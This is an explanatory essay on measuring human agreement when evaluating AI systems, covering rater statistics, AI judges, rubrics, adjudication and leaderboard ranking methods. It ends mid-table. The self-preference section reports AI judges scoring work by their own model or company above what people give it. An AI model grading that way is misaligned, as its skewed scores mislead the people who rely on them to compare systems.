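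But the test can't be used when people hardly agree. Three raters form three pairs, and replacing one rater with a random judge destroys the agreement in two of them, so alpha falls by about two-thirds. If human agreement is 0.60, alpha falls by 0.40 and the judge clearly fails. If human agreement is 0.05, alpha falls by only 0.03, which is less than the permitted 0.095. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random judges start to pass when human agreement is below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below 0.2, including those for images, video and speech. On such tasks, a judge may pass only because the raters agreed so little to begin with.

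### Judging answers to open-ended questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected unusually many ratings for open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Each of 750 AI responses received scores from 25 people, and 25 people said which response they preferred in each of 500 pairs. The researchers compared the average opinion with scores from four AI judges and from six reward models, which developers use in training to predict what people will like. Both kinds of model tracked human opinion less well on responses that divided the raters and on responses that people considered about equally good.

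Some of this drop would happen with any judge, because the agreement ceiling is lower when responses are similar in quality. For example, if the variance of one person's errors is 1 and the variance in true quality falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the ceiling for an average of 25 ratings drops from 0.96 to 0.75. The main analysis doesn't include a held-out human rater, so it is unclear whether a person would have done better than the AI judges. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the original paper's better-known claim that different models give nearly the same answers, but they don't test its findings about judges.

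Single AI judges were also unreliable at predicting human ratings of conversation in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026). Professional scriptwriters wrote hundreds of dialogues for the study. At each turn, a model suggested the next line, and five people compared it with the writer's line for content and style and decided whether it was reasonable. Combining several measures raised the correlation with these ratings by about 30% over single judges, but that doesn't show that the combination is as good as a person. In pilot studies, people had also struggled to say consistently which of two reasonable lines was more reasonable, so the researchers asked for only a yes or no on reasonableness.

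### Why agreement between AI judges isn't enough

Some evaluators use several AI judges and treat agreement between them as a sign of accuracy. This works only if their errors are mostly independent. If each judge's errors have a variance of σ² and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c, the variance of the error in the average of k judges is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)c) / k

With nine judges and a c of 0.6, the variance falls by only 36%, about as much as it would with 1.6 independent judges. Models that learned from similar text may well share errors, and shared errors raise agreement between AI judges just as they do between lawyers.

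*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found this pattern in a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three AI judges agreed with each other far more than three human raters did, with an alpha of 0.41. But even the best judge, GPT-5.5, had a correlation of only 0.33 with the average human score. Disagreement between the human raters lowers the highest correlation a judge could reach, so the judges may be somewhat better than this suggests. Still, their agreement with each other was a poor guide to their agreement with people.

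In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges from different companies decided whether medical answers expressed enough uncertainty when important facts were missing. The judges shared a bias toward leniency. On 50 answers that clinicians had also assessed, they were too lenient 54 times in total and too strict 11 times, compared with the human reference. For much of this comparison, the reference was the stricter of two clinicians, which would make almost anyone look lenient. But the bias matters for safety, and adding judges who share it won't remove it.

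### Self-preference

An AI judge may also favour work by the same model or by other models from the same company, which is called self-preference. A high score for its own work doesn't prove self-preference, since the work may be better. Evaluators have to check whether the judge rates that work more highly than people do when they see the same material.

A high overall agreement rate can hide a judge's bias towards one system. Suppose lawyers compare memos by two AI systems on 100 questions and prefer each system's memo 50 times. A judge built from the first system agrees with the lawyers on 90 questions and prefers the first system's memo on the other ten. The first system's win rate is then 60%, but it would have stayed at 50% if the ten errors had been evenly divided between the systems. An evaluator should therefore report how many of the judge's errors favour each system.

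Patwardhan and colleagues suspected self-preference in GDPval's automated grader. One precaution is to exclude judges made by the company whose system is being tested. In the study of missing medical information, this looked better than a majority vote, but the paper treats it as an idea to test on a larger sample. Using judges from several companies, as Artificial Analysis does, prevents any single company's judge from deciding the result. But if each judge favours its own company's models, models from companies without a judge on the panel are still at a disadvantage.

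### How many human labels can a judge save?

Instead of replacing its lawyers, the firm could use a judge to make their labels go further. The judge grades thousands of memos and the lawyers grade a random sample of the same memos. The firm uses the sample to estimate the judge's bias and corrects the overall result. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the lawyers', and judging is almost free, the best correction of this kind reduces the number of human labels the firm needs for a given precision to

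(1 − r²) × the number without a judge

A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves only a quarter of the labels, and saving half requires a correlation of 0.71.

Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can save more than half the labels. For example, suppose memos are graded pass or fail, 90% of the model's memos deserve a pass, and 90% of the judge's verdicts are correct. Even the most useful judge with this accuracy would fail all the bad memos, which are 10% of the total, and an equal number of good ones, so half its "fail" verdicts would be wrong. In this case r² is 0.44, so the firm saves at most 44% of its labels. As both accuracies approach 100%, the maximum saving approaches 50%.

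This result assumes that each item has a correct label and that the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's outputs. The second assumption is realistic when a company tests a new model that is better than any available judge. It may fail when judging is easier than doing the work, for example because the judge has a detailed rubric that the model didn't see.

Human disagreement limits the savings in another way. If one lawyer grades each memo in the sample with a reliability of 0.50, even an AI judge that always gives the true score will correlate with that lawyer at only 0.71. That judge can save at most half the labels, because the firm still needs enough human labels to average out the lawyer's errors.

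### Where AI judges work well

The case for AI judges is strongest when the criteria are specific. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of AI systems that design software specifications, scores each answer against criteria that it either satisfies or doesn't. The researchers collected nine AI verdicts on each of 39,698 combinations of answer and criterion. That is more than 357,000 verdicts, which would be impractical to collect from experts. Two people checked 852 of the combinations. They agreed with each other 89.6% of the time, and a single AI verdict agreed with a single person's verdict 89.9% of the time on average. The comparison is fair because neither figure involves a pooled label.

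When both people agreed, the majority of the nine AI verdicts matched them 95.8% of the time. On the other 89 combinations, the two people disagreed, so the majority necessarily matched one of them, and these cases can't show whether it was right. In the study of human rights cases, the AI judges also did much better on simple questions than on scores. They matched 96% to 98% of the human labels for whether something occurred, but ranked the quality of the work poorly.

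The law firm could therefore use an AI judge to check whether each memo finds the termination clause and states the notice period, after testing the judge on a sample that lawyers have marked. For disputed items, He and colleagues recommend keeping people. Disagreement between different AI models may help the firm find these items without asking several lawyers to read every memo, since Nakamura and colleagues found that models tended to disagree about the texts that people disagreed about. Running the same judge repeatedly is less likely to work. In *Beyond correlation*, Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with itself was 0.93 even on the sentences where agreement between people was 0.04.

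## How can raters be chosen, counted and instructed to give better scores?

Suppose the law firm has a fixed budget for hiring lawyers to grade its memos. It has to decide how many to hire, how to divide the memos between them and how to handle lawyers who grade strictly. It can also write a more detailed rubric or train the lawyers to apply the same standard. Many of these steps increase agreement, but greater agreement doesn't always mean better scores.

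### How to spend 1,000 ratings

An AI system's average score depends partly on luck, because the firm may have picked easy questions or lenient lawyers. Generalizability theory measures how much each source of luck contributes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, applies it to AI evaluation. If each of k raters scores the system's work on the same n items, the error in the average score has a variance of

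I/n + R/k + E/(nk)

I is the variance between items, and R is the variance in raters' leniency. E is the remaining variance, including interactions between items and raters, such as when a lawyer is harsh only on blunt memos. Adding items shrinks I/n but not R/k.

Suppose I = 1, R = 0.25 and E = 1, and the firm can afford 1,000 ratings. The table shows three ways to allocate them.

| | One lawyer grades 1,000 memos | Ten lawyers all grade the same 100 memos | Ten lawyers grade 100 different memos each |
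|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from items | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Variance from leniency | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Everything else | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.252 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| Standard error, in points | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

With one lawyer, nearly all the error comes from not knowing how strict that lawyer is. Hiring ten lawyers removes most of that error, whether or not they read the same memos. Dividing 1,000 memos among them is slightly better because the average then covers more questions.

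But if no memo gets two scores, the firm can't tell how much its lawyers disagree or which memos they dispute. It could solve this by having two lawyers grade each memo in a sample. The firm would also need 1,000 questions, and good ones can be expensive to write.

Differences in raters' leniency can matter even when they explain little of the disagreement about individual items. In HealthBench, they were a small part of the disagreement, with a variance of 0.0043, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. If one physician graded everything, leniency alone would give the pass rate a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points, however many answers were graded. With ten physicians, that standard error would be about 2.1 points.

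When the same lawyers grade two AI systems, their general leniency cancels out of the comparison, but a lawyer's preference for one system's style does not. The formula still works if I and R stand for how much a system's advantage varies between questions and between lawyers. The Stanford chapter summarizes a design with the generalizability coefficient:

G = P / (P + error variance)

P is the variance in the systems' true average quality. If P is 0.09, I is 1, R is 0.04 and E is 1, then G is 0.68 for one lawyer who grades 1,000 questions, 0.86 for ten lawyers who all grade the same 100 questions, and 0.94 for ten lawyers who divide 1,000 questions between them.

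*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that, with a fixed budget, rating each document once produced more stable system rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The study had only three ratings per item, so it couldn't test large panels.

### Many items or many raters?

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the same choice for tests that score a model by how well it reproduces human labels. A "forest" is many items with few ratings each, and a "tree" is an item with many ratings.

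Their simulator creates three sets of answers for each item, one for the human raters and one each for models A and B. Model A's answers come from the same distribution as the humans', so it is as good as a model can be. Model B's come from that distribution mixed with random noise, which makes up 30% of the mixture in the main results. The researchers then check whether a statistical test can detect that A is better, using totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings and panels of 1 to 500 raters per item.

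To make the simulated raters realistic, they fitted the simulator to five sets of real labels. These cover toxic social media comments (Toxicity), the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensive text judged by people in 21 countries (D3code), and two questions about job-related tweets (Jobs).

The best split depended mainly on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy measures whether the model's most common answer matches the raters'. Total variation compares the full spread of answers. For example, if 60% of people call a comment toxic and the model does so 80% of the time, accuracy counts this as a match, but total variation is 0.4 (0.2 for "toxic" plus 0.2 for "not toxic"). The table shows the smallest budget that separated the two models and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

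| | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, change of job | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When models were compared by accuracy, one or two raters per item usually worked best. Adding raters makes the most common answer more predictable, but this also raises the worse model's score, so the gap between the models can shrink. Comparisons by total variation required many raters because a few people's answers can't show how opinion is spread.

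In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that evaluators often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. The advice to use more than ten raters applies mainly to measures of the spread of opinion, such as total variation. Three to five raters per item is usually more than evaluators need to measure accuracy and far fewer than they need to measure total variation.

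Some of the recommended splits are also impractical. With 240 raters per item, 250 ratings cover one tweet, and with 80 raters per item, 500 ratings cover six conversations. So few items are enough in the simulator because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item. A real AI system might be better than its rival on contracts and worse on tax, and the firm would need many questions to find out which is better overall. The simulated models also give as many answers per item as there are raters, so some of the benefit of a larger panel may come from measuring the models more precisely. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

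The simulator also treats every rating as if it came from a different person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) instead resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. In the Toxicity data, where the same people had labelled comments in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. In DICES, the best panel size for one measure of spread rose from 40 to 100. The generalizability formula predicts such increases, because a lenient person affects the score of every item they rate. The earlier estimates of how many ratings are needed are therefore probably too low for real panels.

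### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

If the firm can't afford more lawyers, it can estimate how strict each one is and adjust the scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, do this with the many-facet Rasch model, which is widely used in educational testing:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ and Pₖ₋₁ are the probabilities that the rater gives a score of k and k − 1. θ is the quality of the work, δ is how demanding the criterion is, and ρ is the rater's severity. τₖ is how reluctant this rater is to move up from k − 1 to k, which helps identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale, a habit called centrality.

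Suppose a lenient lawyer is equally likely to give a memo a 6 or a 7. For a stricter lawyer, whose ρ is higher by 1, the odds of giving a 7 instead of a 6 are lower by a factor of about 2.7, so if that lawyer gives one of these two scores, it will be a 7 only 27% of the time. In the model, a 7 from the stricter lawyer is therefore evidence of better work than a 7 from the lenient one.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to OpenAI's published ratings of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including AI models, human writers and a method that copied an article's first three sentences. In the raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. One of the two had received scores from raters who were severe and avoided the ends of the scale.

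This shows that an adjustment can change which system looks best, but not that the new ranking is correct. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who describe the work as a proof of concept, fitted the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a combined version. The same rater's estimated severity varied between sources, so the quality estimates may not be on a common scale.

The method also depends on how the firm assigns the memos. If one lawyer grades only the AI's memos and another grades only those written by people, the model can't separate the first lawyer's strictness from the quality of the AI's memos. The lawyers need to grade some of the same memos or be linked through memos they share with colleagues. Standard versions of the model assume that severity is constant, according to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026). A firm using them would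 miss a lawyer who gets stricter during the day or is strict only with one AI system.

More importantly, the model measures severity relative to the rest of the panel, so it can't detect an error that all the raters share. If one lawyer gives lower scores because the others keep missing a serious mistake, the model will classify that lawyer as severe and adjust the scores upwards. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating poor fit between the model and the ratings as information about the raters, the items or the quality being measured, instead of adjusting the model until it fits. The firm could likewise ask an unusually strict lawyer for reasons before correcting the scores.

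Correcting for leniency won't remove most disagreement either. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns from HealthBench, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Correcting for leniency is more useful for average scores, where one strict rater can affect a system's result.

### What can a rubric settle?

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large example of grading by rubric. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics that physicians created. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose points for harmful advice as well as gain them for useful advice.

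Suppose a rubric awards 10 points for telling a patient to seek emergency care, 6 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 4 for plain language, and deducts 5 for suggesting an unsafe medicine. An answer that tells the patient in plain language to seek emergency care, but doesn't ask how long the pain has lasted, earns 14 of the 20 points, or 70%. If it also suggests a medicine that one physician considers unsafe and another considers acceptable, the first physician scores it 45% and the second 70%. The rubric shows exactly what they disagree about but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

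Physicians often disagreed about whether answers met HealthBench's criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas cite agreement of 55% to 75% in the original study. In the data they analysed, physicians gave the same verdict in 77.5% of cases, so the original study probably measured agreement differently. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Since 77% of all decisions were passes, two people who passed answers at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about 0.36.

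The disagreement rate was 30.0% for criteria about seeking more context and 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty. Criteria that required a value judgement caused more disagreement than factual ones, but this difference and the length of the text together explained only about 1% of the variation, so better wording alone would probably not remove most of the disagreement. The data cover only 34 criteria that the developers call "consensus" criteria, and don't show whether another group of physicians would have chosen the same criteria or weights.

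*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this disagreement by using questions with factual answers. It has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, written by professionals for Mercor, a company that recruits experts. In one task, the system must give a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. Each task has about four true-or-false criteria on average, and a system passes only if it meets them all.

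An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, checks the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human experts on 736 of 747 decisions (98.5%, kappa 0.96). Brand and Burnham consider an AI judge reasonable for this test because the criteria are relatively objective. Small errors can still add up when a system has to meet every criterion. The judge wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that experts had passed. If these errors were independent, it would fail a fully correct answer with four criteria about 7% of the time. The real rate may be lower, since the judge passed every criterion when it graded the experts' own 480 answers.

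Writing factual criteria also takes care. Vidgen and colleagues asked experts who had not worked on the tasks to complete 96 of them from scratch. Ten percent of these tasks had a minor problem with the instructions, rubric or supporting data, and the researchers then looked for similar problems in the rest of the test.

The main drawback of factual criteria is that they leave out other aspects of good work. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports that investment bankers considered the tasks in GDPval and APEX-Agents too simple and the rubrics incomplete. APEX-Agents has fewer than three criteria per banking task on average, and does not grade whether the work is ready to send to a client. *BankerToolBench* presents a competing test, which is a motive for finding faults in the others, but the objection is reasonable because a memo can state the right notice period and still give bad advice about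 whether to end the contract.

Evidence from other fields also suggests that specific questions are easier to agree on. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessed cancer research papers. No two experts gave the same answer on 7.7% of multiple-choice items and 19.8% of rating-scale items. However, the two formats covered different questions, and the rating-scale items included broad judgements such as a paper's overall reliability. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared two automated evaluators of health advice with a panel of physicians. The evaluator that applied broad principles had a kappa of 0.43 with the physicians, while the one that used yes-or-no criteria had a kappa of 0.79.

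But a long list of criteria doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded each student's research proposal on 36 criteria and each piece of peer feedback on 24. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged only 0.20, partly because nearly all the work got the same score on several criteria. For the proposals, agreement was lowest on content, such as the motivation and methodology. Similarly, the law firm would probably find little disagreement about the notice period and more about whether the advice is sound.

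### Training, discussion and adjudication

Raters usually train in rounds. They score the same items independently, discuss their differences, revise the guidelines and then score new items. Ten people did this for *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), with three sets of 50 documents. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then 0.88. After that, only one person labelled each remaining document, so the study can't show whether the agreement lasted.

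Training doesn't always work this well. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people labelled 120 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks. On one question, they agreed 65.0% of the time at first and 74.2% after a meeting to clarify the criteria, but their kappa was still just 0.31. The raters in Hardy's study of mathematics teaching also agreed poorly, despite their careful preparation.

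Evaluators often settle the remaining disputes by adjudication, in which another expert or a meeting decides the final label. This can also show how serious the disagreements were. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two experts answered questions about cancer patients' records and initially agreed on 65.2% of them. An adjudicator then reviewed most of the disagreements. In 39.2% of the reviewed cases the answers were equivalent, in another 36.4% the difference had no clinical importance, and in only 8.4% was the disagreement clinically significant. The initial figure therefore greatly understated how consistent the experts were on matters that affected patients.

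But an adjudicated label still depends on someone's opinion. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, a study of eye photographs, the final labels agreed more with the second grader (kappa 0.84) than with the first (0.66). The second grader may have been more accurate, or the arbitrator may have shared that grader's standard. The kappas can't show which explanation is right, and an AI system scored against these labels would score higher if it applied the same standard.

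Adjudicating only the cases where an AI disagrees with a person can raise the AI's score but never lower it. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that some studies with a single human grader did this. Suppose an AI agrees with the grader on 80 of 100 images, and an adjudicator sides with the AI on 8 of the other 20. The AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, but nobody checks whether the AI and the grader made the same mistake on any of the 80 images they agreed on.

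Evaluators should also publish the agreement rate from before adjudication, because adjudication leaves only one label per item. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of AI agents that repair software, does this for 32 attempts that two reviewers labelled. The reviewers disagreed in 110 places, and adjudication changed the main reviewer's label in 17 of them. The study also treats the labels with lower agreement as exploratory.

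### Do trained raters judge better, or only alike?

Agreement can rise because the evaluator has made the question easier. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), raters looked for enthymemes, arguments with an unstated part. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.02 to 0.45 as the researchers tightened the guidelines. Some of the gain came after the researchers required raters to write out each argument's premises and conclusion, which probably made the judgements more careful. But the sharpest rise followed a rule that restricted the labels to controversial content. That rule may have suited the project, but it changed the question the raters were answering.

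Raters may also learn each other's habits. When a new person joined two experienced raters in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), overall agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the others found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The experienced raters may have learned to recognize stigma more accurately, or they may just have developed shared habits of their own. One newcomer isn't enough to tell which, but high agreement within an established panel may not extend to other people.

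Discussion can also pressure raters to conform, particularly if they revise their scores afterwards, as SummEval's experts did. *FactPICO* (2024), a study of medical summaries, offers a better test. After evaluators discussed their disagreements, they independently rated 15 documents they had not discussed, and agreed more on these than on the full set of documents that two people had rated. Pressure to conform can't directly explain this, because they had no colleague's scores to accept. The evaluators had apparently learned a shared standard, although the result doesn't show that it was a good one.

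The main reply to both objections is that professional judgement requires shared standards. Lawyers don't decide by personal taste whether a memo on ending a contract should state the notice period. A lawyer trained to check for the notice period is a better grader, even if the training also makes the panel's scores more alike. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that large testing organizations train and calibrate their raters carefully, and cite research that found few large differences in how harshly those raters score. Organizations that evaluate AI more often hire raters for temporary projects, so they may gain more from training them.

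This reply is convincing when the standard comes from the profession or the purpose of the work, but weaker when a panel invents a rule just to end an argument. Suppose the firm's lawyers disagree about how to score cautious advice and agree to deduct two points for every caveat. Their scores will become more consistent, as the labels did in Röttger and colleagues' study of hate speech, but a client who needs to know the risks may be worse served.

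To check what its training has achieved, the firm can ask experienced lawyers from outside the panel to read the guidelines and grade a sample of new memos. If they accept the guidelines but apply them differently from the panel, clearer examples or more practice may help. If they reject the guidelines, the panel has learned one view of good legal advice, and the high agreement among its members is no reason to prefer that view.

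## When should disagreement be reported instead of averaged away?

Suppose ten lawyers rate two memos from 1 to 5. All ten give the first memo a 3. Five give the second a 1 and five give it a 5. Both memos average 3, but the lawyers agree that the first is mediocre and are evenly divided over whether the second is excellent or useless. Hiring more lawyers wouldn't reveal this difference if the firm reported only the average, because both averages would still be 3.

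A partner deciding whether to send the divisive memo would want to know that half the panel would have stopped it. A client who likes blunt advice might want that memo. The AI's developer would also treat the two memos differently, improving the mediocre one but finding out why people disagree about the other.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which four people rated how closely two questions matched in meaning, from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average of 1.25 suggests a weak match, which none of the four raters reported.

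Averaging works better when raters make independent mistakes than when they have different preferences. Evaluators who insist on agreement when people's views differ can end up with scores that mean little. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* describes a study of television violence that used strict definitions to achieve high agreement, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series.

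### When majority preference runs in a circle

Head-to-head comparisons can also hide disagreement. Suppose three lawyers rank the work of three AI systems.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1 | A | B | C |
| Lawyer 2 | B | C | A |
| Lawyer 3 | C | A | B |

From best to worst, lawyer 1 ranks the systems A, B, C, lawyer 2 ranks them B, C, A, and lawyer 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each lawyer is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Whichever system the firm puts first, two of the three lawyers prefer the same alternative.

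The medieval philosopher Ramon Llull described this problem and the Marquis de Condorcet later formalized it, according to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). The paper proposes that a mixture of consistent rankings may also explain why a language model's preferences are sometimes circular.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a single score for each response can match every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycles, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce a cycle. As the number of responses grows, a cycle becomes almost certain, provided that people's rankings are partly random and no response is overwhelmingly more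 popular than the others. Cycles may be rarer among real AI systems, because some are clearly better than others.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the MMLU exam's 57 subjects. However, the "voters" were measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length, and the researchers searched many combinations of measures and models for a cycle. This is good evidence that different measures conflict, but it doesn't show how often people's preferences form a cycle.

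### What does one number per system assume?

Public leaderboards can't show a cycle, because they give each system one number. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A simple win rate would reward models that happened to face weak opponents, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength, s:

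P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A system with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. A computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely.

LMArena originally used Elo ratings, which change after every comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K controls the size of the change. If K is 32 and two systems have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. *SciArena* (2025) explains that these ratings depend on the order of the votes, whereas Bradley-Terry uses all the votes at once.

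Both methods assume that A has the same chance of beating B for every voter, so they treat differences in taste as noise around a shared ranking. In the lawyers' cycle, each system wins half its comparisons, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same strength. It therefore predicts an even split in every comparison, although the lawyers split two to one each time. The leaderboard would show a three-way tie, even though every lawyer could easily rank the systems.

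*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models and two populations. In the first population, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second contains ten equal groups with different rankings, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Every head-to-head result is the same in both populations, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from a to f in both. If people try only the top three, everyone in the second population will find their favourite, but 40% of the first will see only the three models they like least.

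Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule called local stability to protect large minorities. Under this rule, no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same outside model to all of a leaderboard's top k models. In the divided population, the top three models (a, b and c) break the rule because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f satisfies the rule.

The ranking method needs several votes from each user, because single votes can't distinguish the two populations. Its proven guarantee is also weak. For a chosen set of k models, it limits the dissatisfied group to roughly 16/k of users, which has no effect unless k is more than 16. In experiments based partly on LMArena data, the method did much better than its guarantee, while the Bradley-Terry ranking sometimes broke the rule.

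Votes also leave out how strongly people prefer one memo to another. Suppose 60 clients find A's memo 1 point more useful than B's, and 40 find B's 3 points more useful. A wins 60% of the votes, but B's memo is 0.6 points more useful on average. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that votes and average benefit can favour different systems.

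It is less clear how much real users differ. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The average correlation between these and the overall ranking was 0.43 using Elo ratings and only 0.04 using Bradley-Terry. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most individuals.

These correlations probably exaggerate the differences in taste. The users submitted an average of 59 queries each, and the data cover 20 models, so a typical user saw each model only about six times. A win rate from six comparisons has a standard error of around 20 percentage points, so even people with identical tastes would get quite different rankings. The paper tests whether the correlations differ from zero, but it would be better to compare them with the correlations between rankings based on 59 votes drawn at random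 from all users. The method of calculation also seems to matter a lot, since the same votes produced both 0.43 and 0.04.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) provides different evidence against the assumption that one score can describe each model, finding that Arena votes violate it when two models are similar. Differences between voters could explain this, but so could the difficulty of choosing between similar answers, and Arena's data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

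### When one rater accepts several answers

A single rater can also be undecided for good reason. A lawyer asked whether a memo is "misleading" may consider both yes and no correct because the word has more than one reasonable interpretation. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). A response set records every answer the rater considers reasonable, instead of the single answer a forced choice allows.

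The rating format can change which AI judge an evaluator selects. Suppose the firm's lawyers think both answers are reasonable for 100 borderline memos, but choose the more favorable one when they have to pick.

| | Response set | Forced choice | Forced-choice agreement with the lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Yes and no | No | — |
| Judge X | Yes and no | Yes | 0% |
| Judge Y | No | No | 100% |

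Judge Y looks perfect and judge X useless, even though judge X shares the lawyers' opinion. If the firm wants to hold back every memo that someone could reasonably call misleading, judge X will make the right decision on all 100 memos and judge Y on none.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore compare response sets. For each item, they calculate the share of raters who accept each answer. If 60% of lawyers accept "yes" and 90% accept "no", the shares are 0.6 and 0.9, which add up to more than 1 because some lawyers accept both. They get the judge's shares by running it several times. Its error on one item is

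error = Σ (judge's share − lawyers' share)²

A judge with shares of 0.5 and 0.7 would have an error of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. The evaluator averages this error over all items.

The experiments tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The researchers took the top-ranked judge under each measure of agreement and tested it on two practical jobs, deciding which AI outputs to block and estimating how many outputs had a certain property. Judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In one case, a forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

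The datasets didn't include human response sets, so the researchers simulated them. They varied the probability that a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. When this probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of answers, did almost as well as response sets. Because the response sets were simulated, the experiments show how much harm forced choices can do, but not how often they do it with real raters.

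Evaluators need to collect response sets for only some items. In the experiments, about 100 items with both kinds of rating recovered most of the benefit. Evaluators can also add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, as GDPval does.

### Reporting the spread of opinion

The simplest alternative to an average is to publish every rating with an anonymous label for the rater. Anyone can then calculate the average, the spread or the agreement between particular raters. All four datasets in the LeWiDi competition do this and also give the raters' ages and genders. Publishing ratings takes little extra work once an evaluator has collected them, though personal details could make some raters identifiable.

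Evaluators can score the predictions of an AI that predicts ratings, such as an AI judge, against the full distribution of human ratings. Leonardelli and colleagues use two measures. Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares of each rating, like the total variation measure described earlier. Wasserstein distance is how far the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the actual ones. The table applies both to the divisive memo, which received five 1s and five 5s.

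| Prediction | Error in the average | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
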